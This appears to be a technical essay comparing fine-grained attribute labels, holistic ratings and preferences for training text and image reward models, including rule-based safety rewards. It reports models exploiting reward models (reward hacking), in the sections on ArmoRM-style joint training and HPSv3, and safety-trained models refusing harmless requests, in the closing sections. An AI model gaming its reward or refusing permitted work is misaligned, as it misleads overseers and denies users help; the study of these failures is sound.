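Every reward model in the comparison started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, and its overall score is the average accuracy over four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

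| Labels used in training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with regular loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |

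### Four more attributes, no gain

The first two rows show the effect of finer criteria. Adding four attributes to the helpfulness rating did not improve the reward model, even though the five-attribute version used ten judgments per pair of answers and the helpfulness version used two. The five-attribute version also had an unfair advantage. To combine its five outputs into one score, Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench itself. That search could have put all the weight on helpfulness, yet the best combination still fell short of the model trained only on helpfulness.

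This is unsurprising given what the labels contain. In HelpSteer2, correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness, so it adds very little information, while verbosity has a correlation of 0.06 and is nearly irrelevant to which answer people prefer. The benchmark also measures overall preference and correctness, and holistic labels record overall preference directly. The result might have been different if the benchmark had measured which answer was shorter or simpler.

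The comparison also leaves out a reward model trained on the four specific attributes without helpfulness. It therefore shows that adding these criteria to a good holistic rating brought no improvement, but it doesn't test whether they could replace that rating. The other rows all compare one form of holistic label with another.

### What preference strength adds

Preferences did about as well as helpfulness ratings (92.7 against 93.0) when a scaled loss accounted for the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the data matters more than its format. The scaled loss gained 1.2 points over the regular one, while the margin loss gained nothing, which is consistent with Meta's decision to drop it.

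Strength may not be a purely holistic label, though. Under the guidelines, annotators were to use "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions, and "much better" when one answer was correct and the other was not. Multiplying the loss by strength therefore also gives those two criteria more weight than style and formatting. It is unclear how much this explains the gain, because scores rose for difficult chat and safety but fell from 97.9 to 96.0 for mathematics and code.

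### Ratings first, then preferences

The best result came from training on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences with the scaled loss. The two kinds of label mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference and the difference in helpfulness. But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of cases. The guidelines include an example of two accurate answers about photosynthesis that differ only because one has better formatting and a few more facts. Both could easily get the same rating on a five-point scale, but a direct comparison separates them.

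Some of that consistency may come from the instructions, which told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. Annotators who follow the same tiebreak will agree with one another whether or not the shorter answer is better.

When the group converted the old ratings into pairs and used those in the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than after the first stage. This suggests that the preferences contributed something new and that a second round of training was not enough by itself. Reversing the order gave only 92.2, probably because Bradley–Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5 and the model then had to fit them to a scale from 0 to 4. Plain preferences in the second stage didn't help either, so the gain depended on preference strength as well as on the new comparisons.

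Preferences were also better than ratings for training the policy itself. The group used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to fairly simple requests, the policy scored 40.4 when trained on real preferences and 32.6 when trained on pairs converted from ratings. On Arena Hard, which has harder requests, the scores were 52.8 and 47.7, both below the 55.7 the model scored before this training.

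### Written reasons as training text

The annotators' written reasons state which qualities decided each choice, but training a model to write such reasons gave a lower RewardBench score than training on the choices alone. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read two answers, write a human-style justification and then name the winner. It scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model trained only on the choice in the same two-answer format.

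This is a fair test of one way to use reasons, which is to have a model imitate them before giving a verdict. The results were poor, and the group suspects that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively by itself than by copying people's explanations. But there were only about 6,600 tasks, and annotators had almost no guidance on how to write. Around half of the sentences that named the winner gave no reason, although most annotators went on to elaborate. More text did help within this format, as the score fell to 86.1 with one justification per pair instead of up to three.

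Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had more success with reasons that the model wrote itself. They used reinforcement learning to train a reward model that writes a critique before it scores an answer. It reached 82.7 per cent on RM-Bench and 75.1 per cent on JudgeBench, two harder tests, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same preferences. Much of the improvement may come from the base model, because the critique-writing model started from a different one that could already reason, and an attempt using the Bradley–Terry model's base had failed.

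### How much one benchmark can settle

Several of the gaps on RewardBench are too small to support firm conclusions. If all 2,985 tasks counted equally, a score of 93 would have a standard error of about half a point, not counting random variation between training runs. The group also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. The 0.6-point gap between using five attributes and using helpfulness alone could easily be noise, so it is safer to conclude that the extra attributes did not noticeably help than that they did harm.

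The gain from combining the two formats is also fragile. After publication, the group learned that 42 of its training prompts shared some wording with RewardBench prompts. Retrained without them, the best model scored 93.3 instead of 93.7, only 0.3 above the helpfulness model, which was not retrained. All these results come from a single 70-billion-parameter base model, so a smaller model, or one that has learned less about what people want, might benefit more from the additional attributes.

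By May 2025 the group had stopped using RewardBench. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper points out that top models scored above 95 per cent on it, and that some tasks contained clues to the right answer, such as correct mathematical answers being formatted differently from incorrect ones. The new dataset has 40,476 pairs, covering 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. Each pair is released with a preference, its strength and a short reason. The group kept the scaled loss.

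Training on more preferences did not always produce a better reward model. On RM-Bench, a model trained on only the 8,063 multilingual pairs scored 82.4, while one trained on all the pairs scored 78.5. Answer length was a large part of the reason. RM-Bench includes versions of the same comparison in which the wrong answer is longer than the right one. On these, the accuracy of a model trained on the English pairs fell from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7 to 78.3. Both models learned from holistic labels, so the bias toward longer answers depends heavily on which answers and annotators a dataset includes.

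Reward models with high benchmark scores did not always train better chatbots either. When Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English one but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. A difference of about a point on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence about which labels produce a better chatbot.

### Yes-or-no criteria from written comments

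In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the model had to imitate the annotators' prose. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made better use of such prose by turning it into criteria. A language model read the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments and extracted statements that an answer either satisfies or doesn't. If an annotator wrote that some code would benefit from inline comments, the label became "includes inline comments: no". The extractor had to quote the passage that supported each label, which reduced the number of invented labels.

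The method then kept a criterion only if each of the other annotators had raised something similar about the same answer. This reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging duplicates. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched the label 89 per cent of the time. A looser filter left 95,000 labels and a stricter one left 11,000, and both produced weaker reward models.

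The finished reward model takes in a prompt, an answer and any criterion in words. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The group compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers, and also tested versions with a single fixed criterion:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
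| Yes or no, trained and tested on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested on accuracy only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested on a suitable one | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The last row is well ahead of the first, but the experimenters told that model which criterion to apply for each category of the benchmark and didn't give the Bradley–Terry model this information. On JudgeBench, choosing a suitable criterion accounts for 5.4 of the 7.4 points, and training on many criteria instead of helpfulness alone didn't improve the score. On RM-Bench, training on many criteria seems to have added about 2 points. Stronger baselines were also available, since the best Bradley–Terry models from the *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper had scored 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench with selected parts of the data.

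The group also built PrincipleBench, with 487 pairs in which one answer meets a named criterion and the other fails it. The criterion model scored 91.6 per cent and the Bradley–Terry model 89.5 per cent, a difference of only about ten pairs on a test that should favour criterion labels. The criterion model identified every repetitive answer, while the Bradley–Terry model was slightly better at identifying inaccurate ones. Answers that fail on one criterion are often worse overall, so a holistic model can do well without being given the criterion.

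The gap was larger in policy training. Qwen3-32B's score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the criterion rewards and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry rewards. But the criterion rewards here came from a second model that reasons at length before it answers yes or no, using roughly a hundred times as much compute per score. Some of the eight-point difference is surely due to that. The comparison also didn't hold annotators' effort equal, because writing a comment of 50 to 250 words on each answer takes far longer than giving a preference.

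The advantage in control is easier to accept, because a user can describe a new criterion in words and get a score from the reward model in under a tenth of a second, without retraining it or tuning any weights.

### Attributes as a guard against reward hacking

Newer reward models tend to combine attribute ratings with preferences. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes how ArmoRM, one of the best-known, does this. The model first learns to predict attribute ratings, then freezes that part and trains a small network on preferences to set the attributes' weights, instead of searching for weights on a benchmark.

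Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, jointly train a shared network with one output for preferences and another set for attributes. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error on the ratings. The attribute labels came from HelpSteer2, restricted to material already in the preference dataset, so the joint model was trained on the same answers as a preference-only baseline, with extra labels on some of them.

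Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy could exploit the reward model on unfamiliar prompts. They had a 2-billion-parameter model write up to 405 answers to each prompt, picked the answer that each reward model scored highest, and had a larger reward model grade the picks in place of human judges. The joint model resisted exploitation better than the baselines, both in this test and in reinforcement learning. It did about as well when they used only its preference score and ignored its attribute outputs, so the benefit came from training the shared network on the attribute ratings.

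Training the two parts separately and averaging their scores worked much worse. In the test with many candidate answers, the average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model had too little data.

These results are consistent with the finding that extra attributes failed to improve RewardBench scores. Without those attributes, a reward model can rank ordinary answers just as well but still be easier to exploit once a policy is trained against it. But HelpSteer2's ratings include helpfulness, and none of the baselines in this experiment added that rating alone, so the protection might come from the four specific attributes or from having helpfulness as a second holistic label in a different format.

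## Attribute scores for generated images on a fixed budget

NVIDIA's researchers compared attribute ratings with preferences on the same answers, but they didn't account for the cost of the five-attribute model's extra labels. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) assigned a cost to every label in a study of text-to-image models. In the main experiment, a reward model trained only on overall ratings did better than one that used attribute labels, and its advantage grew once each attribute label had a cost. This happened even though images look like a promising case for finer labels, since an image can be attractive and still ignore half the prompt.

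### Attributes first, then a score

The finer-grained reward model works in two stages. A small neural network $f$ takes in an image and its prompt, together written $x$, and predicts $M$ attributes. A linear formula then turns the predictions into one score:

$$(\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_M) = f(x), \qquad R(x) = b + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \hat s_m$$

The network learns from attribute labels, and logistic regression then fits the weights $w_m$ and the constant $b$ to people's overall ratings, so the model needs both kinds of label. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because everything that affects the final score passes through the named attributes.

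Collins and colleagues use the prompt "An owl family jumping around in the forest" as an illustration. Here is how one image might score, with made-up numbers and a constant of zero:

| Attribute | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Distorted | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Shows the action in the prompt | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The image scores 0.9, mainly because the owls aren't jumping. If they were, and that prediction rose to 0.9, the score would be 3.0. Someone who disagrees with a prediction can correct it and recalculate. As with any fixed list of criteria, the score doesn't reflect anything the list leaves out. A model that predicts an overall score directly from the image doesn't have this drawback.

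### Overall ratings predicted better

The images came from an existing set of about 5,000 made by the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a particular use, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide. Collins and colleagues averaged these ratings and divided the images into good and bad.

Models supplied all the attribute labels for training. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, judged whether each image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. Another system turned each prompt into questions, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is green, and checked them against the image. This produced four more attributes, which measured how well the image matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt.

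The researchers then used ROC-AUC to measure how well each reward model told good images from bad ones on new prompts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a random good image above a random bad one. Given the same number of training images, the direct model did better than the two-stage models. Using both groups of attributes worked better than using image quality alone, but still not as well as the direct model.

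The comparison is more lopsided once labeling costs are included. The largest two-stage model needs 13 labels per image: 12 for attributes and one overall rating. If every label costs the same, a budget of 1,300 labels covers 1,300 images for the direct model but only 100 for the two-stage model. The earlier calculation, which found a tie at equal budgets, assumed that the designer already knew the weights, but here the second stage has to learn them from overall ratings.

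The direct model predicted ratings better than the two-stage model, but people showed no clear preference for its choices in a new test. The researchers generated new images for the test prompts, scored them with both reward models, and selected 194 pairs on which the models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6 per cent of judgments and the two-stage model's in 24.9 per cent, and were unsure in the other 49.5 per cent. The new images came from a different generator, so the direct model's advantage in predicting ratings may not have extended to them.

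### What an attribute costs in time

Participants also compared the same pairs on each of the eight image attributes, in separate tasks. The last column below shows the average time divided by the share of definite answers, calculated from the published figures.

| Which image is... | Average time | Unsure | Time per definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 52.7 s | 49.5% | 104 s |
| More distorted | 56.1 s | 31.3% | 82 s |
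| More photorealistic | 19.4 s | 37.5% | 31 s |
| Brighter | 18.4 s | 43.6% | 33 s |
| More visually compelling | 16.2 s | 63.6% | 45 s |
| More captivating | 20.2 s | 62.5% | 54 s |
| More chaotic | 24.1 s | 73.9% | 92 s |
| More disturbing | 19.2 s | 83.2% | 114 s |
| Funnier | 12.8 s | 98.6% | 914 s |

Asking which image was funnier was the quickest question, but it produced by far the fewest definite answers for the budget because almost nobody could choose. "Unsure" was the only alternative to choosing an image, so it presumably covers pairs in which neither picture was funny. For the same budget, the photorealism and brightness questions each produced about three times as many definite answers as the overall question.

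The eight attribute questions together took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as the overall question. Assuming that every label costs the same made them eight times as expensive, which overstated the cost of attribute labels. The assumption also counted an average of nine people's ratings as one label, which favours the overall ratings unless each attribute would need nine people too. But cheaper attribute labels would only narrow the gap, because the direct model was ahead even when both models had the same images.

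### When the right attributes are known

The attributes may have been the wrong ones, so the second experiment used an artificial target whose attributes the researchers knew. A short decision tree labelled each image good or bad using PaLI's answers on whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. The reward models received only the image this time, because the prompt did not affect the target.

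A two-stage model trained on those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding the remaining attributes helped little, so they would not have been worth paying for. A model trained only on attributes outside the tree did far worse, because the nearest substitutes available to its second stage, such as "captivating" for "visually compelling", were not close enough.

This experiment is a very favourable test for attribute labels. The tree used PaLI's answers as the truth, so the labels on the three relevant attributes contained no errors. The target may also have suited a linear formula. Suppose an image counts as good only if it is photorealistic, compelling and not chaotic. Scoring 1 for each of the first two qualities and −1 for chaos gives good images a total of 2 and all others 1 or less. The experiment shows that finer labels can help when the designer knows exactly what matters, but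 it doesn't measure how often designers know this.

### Why the attributes fell short

The mismatch between PaLI and people could explain a lot. A network trained on PaLI's labels for "captivating" also learns the mistakes in them, and the artificial target hides this problem. The prompt-matching labels were also flawed, because an image automatically counted as matching on actions if its prompt produced no questions about actions. The first experiment compared overall ratings from people with attribute labels from AI systems, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if people supplied both.

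The linear formula may also be at fault, because it gives each attribute the same weight for every prompt. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) let the weights depend on the prompt in a reward model for text. Their method also selected which attribute labels to acquire, favouring those predicted to be most informative. The model's attribute predictions improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, which made it easier to inspect, but its accuracy on overall preferences was about the same.

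A linear formula can work well for images. For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid trained annotators to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about each of 48,000 images. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on a balanced sample of the answers, then fitted linear weights to 44,000 human preferences. On a standard test, the resulting scores agreed with human preferences 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for HPSv2, a reward model trained on overall preferences. On the team's own test of 500 image pairs, VisionReward scored 59.5 per cent and HPSv2 55.6 per cent.

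VisionReward also became more accurate as the number of questions grew. That needn't conflict with the decision-tree result, where three questions already covered everything that mattered. Annotators gave about 3 million answers, but fine-tuning used only 97,680 of them after the team balanced the yes and no answers. VisionReward is therefore evidence that human attribute labels and a linear formula can be competitive, but not that this approach uses annotation efficiently.

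The image features, which Collins and colleagues took from existing models and never adjusted, probably mattered as well. Even with the right three attributes, the two-stage model fell short of a perfect score on the artificial target, and the researchers suggest that the features may be responsible. Weak features affect the direct model too, so they can't explain its lead unless they represent overall appeal better than they represent the individual attributes.

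The most convincing explanation is that nobody knew which criteria the raters were using. The researchers chose the eight image attributes partly for variety, and some had little to do with whether a picture would suit a slide. In the first experiment, the fitted formula put most of its weight on how well the image matched the prompt. The second experiment shows how much the wrong list of attributes can hurt results. However, no single run separates this problem from the effect of errors in the AI labels, and both may well have contributed.

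### People marking faults on the picture

Collins and several of the same colleagues also worked on *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), which had a much more positive result. Annotators reviewed 18,000 generated images. They clicked on areas that were distorted or implausible and on areas that didn't match the prompt, and marked the words in the prompt that the image didn't depict correctly. They also rated plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5.

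Three people annotated each image, and the work took about 3,000 hours in total. Each person spent roughly 200 seconds per image, about four times as long as one overall comparison took in the later study. The researchers then trained a model to predict all these labels.

To test whether the predictions were useful, the researchers used Muse, an image generator, to make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. For each prompt, they selected the image with the highest predicted plausibility and kept it if its score passed a threshold. They then trained Muse further on the kept images. Six people compared the further-trained Muse with the original on 100 prompts, and judged its images more plausible in about 52 per cent of cases and less plausible in 17 per cent.

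This is good evidence that the labels can improve an image generator, though the conditions were more favorable than in the later study because people supplied the attribute labels and the final test measured the same attribute that guided training. But the comparison was with an untrained baseline. Liang and colleagues also had overall ratings for the same images, but they don't report filtering Muse's images by predicted overall quality instead. So the result doesn't show that plausibility labels beat overall ones, at an equal budget or otherwise.

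Marks on the image can also guide repairs, which an overall score can't do. The researchers turned predicted fault areas into a mask and had Muse redraw only the masked area. They show convincing examples but don't report a success rate. Faults such as a missing object are harder to locate because an annotator has nowhere to click on the picture. The model's maps of mismatched areas were less accurate than its maps of distortions, and the model found only about a third of the words that annotators had marked as wrong.

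More detailed feedback does not always help with repairs. *RPO* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote better editing instructions directly from an image and its prompt than when it first wrote a critique and worked from that. Because the model wrote the critiques itself, this result is not evidence about human marks, but it shows that an extra descriptive step can lose information.

### Working backwards from preferences

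When it is unclear which criteria matter, a model can infer them from people's choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a way to do this with as few as 100 preference pairs. A vision-language model is given two images and told which one people preferred, then writes criteria that would explain the choice. A separate call checks whether applying the criteria selects the same image, and the model revises or discards those that don't. It then merges the remaining criteria into one rubric, with themes such as lighting, anatomy and legible text.

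A judge with this rubric in its instructions then compares new images and gives one overall verdict, so there are no attribute scores to add up or weights to fit. The criteria change how the judge reaches its verdict, but the image generator still trains on a holistic label, with a reward of +1 for the winning image and −0.1 for the losing one.

The paper includes the control that most studies in this area lack, which is to train with the same judge and no rubric. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. These are the scores for two image generators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge:

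| Training | FLUX.1-dev | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Judge without a rubric | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Judge with the rubric | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The judge's unaided verdicts produced 0.11 of the 0.14 gain for FLUX, while the rubric contributed half of the gain for BAGEL. The rubric helped with all three judges and on every benchmark in the paper, so its effect is likely real, although the paper doesn't report variation between training runs for the image results. The effect is modest, and the abstract's claim that the bottleneck is a lack of explicit criteria rather than of knowledge seems too strong for FLUX.

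The method also needs more supervision than the figure of 100 pairs suggests. With the rubric, Gemini agreed with human preferences on 78.3 per cent of pairs in a large test set, slightly more than HPSv3 (76.9 per cent), a reward model trained on a large preference dataset. But Gemini reached 76.6 per cent without any rubric, so nearly all of the method's efficiency came from what Gemini had learned before.

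Showing judges examples of human preferences, with reasons, made a much larger difference. Adding these examples to the instructions for writing the rubric raised Gemini's agreement to 90.8 per cent. They came from the training portion of the same benchmark, so Gemini may have learned preferences particular to that benchmark. The examples also made Gemini less sensitive to the order of the images. Swapping the two images lowered its accuracy by 30 points without a rubric, 28 with the automatic rubric and 9 with the human examples.

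Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, kept the two-stage design but had the data choose the attributes. A vision-language model proposes criteria from 256 preference pairs and scores both images on each one. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the first image's lead on criterion $j$ in pair $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 when people preferred the first image and −1 otherwise, the weights minimise

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(z_i \sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}\Big)$$

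The first term penalizes every weight, which pushes the weights of weak or redundant criteria to exactly zero, and the second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The method then finds pairs it still ranks wrongly, asks the vision-language model what the criteria missed, and refits the weights. This step addresses the missing attributes that hurt Collins and colleagues' model. Kao and colleagues report that the method beats strong reward models on an outside benchmark. However, they used an existing reward model to help select the 256 pairs, so more human labels went into the method than that number suggests.

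Other systems write new criteria for every prompt. In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write ten yes-or-no checks per prompt and used the share that an image passed as its reward. With this reward, a generator built on a 3.8-billion-parameter language model improved from 0.762 to 0.847 on GenEval, compared with at most 0.809 for six other rewards. The gain was especially large for counting objects. But *RubricRL* also used o4-mini in place of the models behind the other rewards, so the gain can't all be credited to the checklist. *RubricRM* (2026) trains a reward model to write the criteria and their weights for each request before it scores the images.

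### Protecting one quality while improving another

Separate scores can keep training from improving one quality at the expense of another. Xu and colleagues tested this on a video generator, using VisionReward to select about 5,000 training pairs in two ways. Choosing winners by total score lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while choosing only pairs whose winner was at least as good on every dimension raised it to 1.766. Motion declined with both methods, but less with the second. The comparison isolates the benefit of keeping the scores separate, but VisionReward also graded the videos, so the result needs confirmation from human raters.

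Holistic reward models can also miss criteria. Kao and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv3 and prompted it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that widely used reward models share a weakness in detecting visual artifacts, and that adding a reward for this criterion consistently reduces them. A designer who finds such a gap can fix it without collecting new overall ratings.

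## Written safety rules against human comparison data

In the image experiments, researchers had to guess which criteria people were using. Safety training usually doesn't require this guesswork, because the company that builds a model decides which requests it should refuse and usually writes that down. The difficulty is turning this policy into a reward. Developers can explain the policy to annotators and collect overall judgments, or they can turn each rule into a separate question.

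### One rule at a time

DeepMind tried asking annotators about each safety rule separately with a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats and financial advice. They showed each annotator one rule, asked them to try to get the chatbot to break it, and then asked whether the chatbot had broken it. For comparison, other annotators got a single general rule against harmful statements.

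The group collected 538 conversations aimed at specific rules and 540 aimed at the general one. Two raters then independently judged every conversation against every rule. Most studies of finer labels lack such repeated judgments of the same text in both forms. In this study, raters agreed more on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, read like kappa) than on whether it broke the general one (0.37).

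Annotators were also better at provoking violations when they knew which kind to look for. Those given the general rule seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though their instructions listed it. But about 3 per cent of the conversations aimed at the general rule revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

Glaese and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the same conversations. The rule-by-rule classifier predicted whether a conversation broke a named rule, and the general one predicted whether it broke any rule. On the second task, the rule-by-rule classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training conversations, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it.

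That reduces the number of conversations needed, but not the number of judgments, because raters had judged each conversation on every rule. The general classifier received all those verdicts collapsed into one label. Some of the gap may also come from the classifiers' designs rather than the labels. The rule-by-rule classifier took the rule as text and answered yes or no in words, which lets a language model use what it already knows about threats or medical advice. The general classifier used a newly added output layer.

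### From a policy to a number

Sparrow needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations, by OpenAI's count. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) kept the idea of separate rules but had a language model do most of the judging.

They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, using comparisons that involved no unsafe requests. Their policy sorts requests into three groups. Requests for criminal advice, for example, call for a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who mentions self-harm should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress but declines to describe methods. The model should comply with everything else, including harmless requests that sound dangerous.

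The smallest unit of the method is a proposition, a true-or-false statement about an answer. There are 21 propositions, such as "contains an apology" and "uses judgmental language". For each one, a judge model receives the policy and some examples and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability that the judge assigns to "yes".

Rules then state which combinations are good. When a request calls for a hard refusal, an ideal answer apologises, refuses and adds nothing else. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks lowest. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the chance that an answer belongs in each of five such classes. These chances and the individual probabilities are the features $\phi_i$ in a weighted sum, which is added to the helpfulness score:

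$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Suppose someone asks for malware. One answer is a plain refusal, and another adds that only a criminal would ask. The numbers here are made up, and the example uses just three propositions:

| | Weight | Plain refusal | Judgmental refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| States that it can't comply | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
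| Uses judgmental language | −2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward from the rules | | 1.25 | −0.35 |
| Helpfulness score | | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total reward | | 1.45 | 0.05 |

The helpfulness model slightly prefers the judgmental answer, but the rules put the plain refusal 1.4 points ahead.

Mu and colleagues didn't choose the weights by hand in their main runs. They fitted them by minimising a hinge loss over pairs of answers that the rules rank:

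$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, as it does in the table. If the weight on judgmental language were −1, the totals would be 1.55 and 0.95, a lead of only 0.6. The loss would then be 0.4, so fitting would make the weight more negative. But the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling slightly as the gap widens.

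The pairs needed no human ranking because a model wrote each answer to match a given description. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, it might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer with the disallowed content. There were only about 20 weights to fit, so roughly 300 prompts per group were enough, and fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The policy also trained on the ideal answers as examples before reinforcement learning.

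### Fewer needless refusals

For the comparison, annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues turned those ratings into pairs and added them to the reward model's training data. Researchers on the team then judged answers from the finished models to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
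|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparison data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, $2ab/(a+b)$, so it is low if either is low. The model trained on human data refused about one harmless request in seven. For example, it refused a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

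The rules clearly did better at avoiding needless refusals, but F1 makes the overall result look simpler than it is. By that score, human safety data was worse than no safety training. F1 counts refusing a baseball question and giving bomb instructions as equally bad, and few developers would agree. The rules also beat the model with no safety training by only 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score.

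The models differed more on harder prompts. The group tested them on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used an outside classifier, Llama Guard, to check the answers. It rated as safe 85.7 per cent of answers from the baseline model, 95.2 per cent from the model trained with rules and 98.8 per cent from the model trained with human data. The rules cut unsafe answers by about two thirds, but still left about four times as many as the human data did. A developer who cares mostly about avoiding unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

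Mu and colleagues' automated evaluation applies the same propositions that supplied the reward to new prompts, so it has the same weakness as the use of Perspective in the toxicity experiment. This doesn't seem to have created the main result, because the rules' advantage over human data was larger in the human evaluation (5.4 points of F1) than in the automated one (3.3 points).

### What the rules added

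The main comparison changes several things besides the form of the label. A model replaced human annotators, synthetic examples replaced human ones, and the verdicts went straight into the reward instead of first training a reward model. Runs with a smaller policy, scored automatically, help to separate some of these changes:

| Safety training | F1 | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 89.9 | 0.0% |
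| Human data | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Human data cut to 518 answers | 81.5 | 1.2% |
| Rules | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Human data, plus the rule reward | 93.9 | 83.5% |
| Synthetic examples without the rule reward | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| Rule reward without synthetic examples | 92.2 | 61.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the fifth row and the second, because those two runs differ only in the added rule reward, which raised F1 by 8.2 points. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data gave a similar gain, from 87.7 to 94.2. These results are good evidence that rules can correct a holistic reward model that has learned to be too cautious.

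The synthetic examples and the rule reward each gave a little over half of the total improvement in F1 when used alone, but the examples without the reward left refusal style at zero.

The version trained on human data scored best on style, which counts against finer labels. Several propositions describe faults of style, and the same propositions were also used for scoring, yet training on overall ratings produced better style. The two versions were about equal before reinforcement learning, at 54 and 56 per cent, so the difference comes mainly from the reward. People with detailed instructions can apparently convey a fairly subtle requirement through a single rating.

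No run directly tests the central question. A direct test would have the same judge give each answer one overall rating based on the whole policy, and use that rating as the reward. Mu and colleagues observe that language models classify single propositions more accurately than they rate answers against a long policy, but give no figures.

### How an instruction disappeared

The human-data model in these tables was a second attempt. The first refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, and so also got a perfect safety score.

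The problem came from which answers the annotators compared, not from a requirement in their instructions. They had to collect four varied answers to each prompt, but were not told how often to include a refusal when the request was harmless. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a bad refusal. Across the dataset, high-ranked refusals outnumbered low-ranked ones three to one.

An annotator who ranks four answers to a harmless question produces six pairwise comparisons. If all four answers try to help, none of the comparisons shows that refusing would have been worse, however carefully the annotator ranks them. The reward model ended up scoring refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers, and the policy learned to refuse such requests. Safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to cause this problem.

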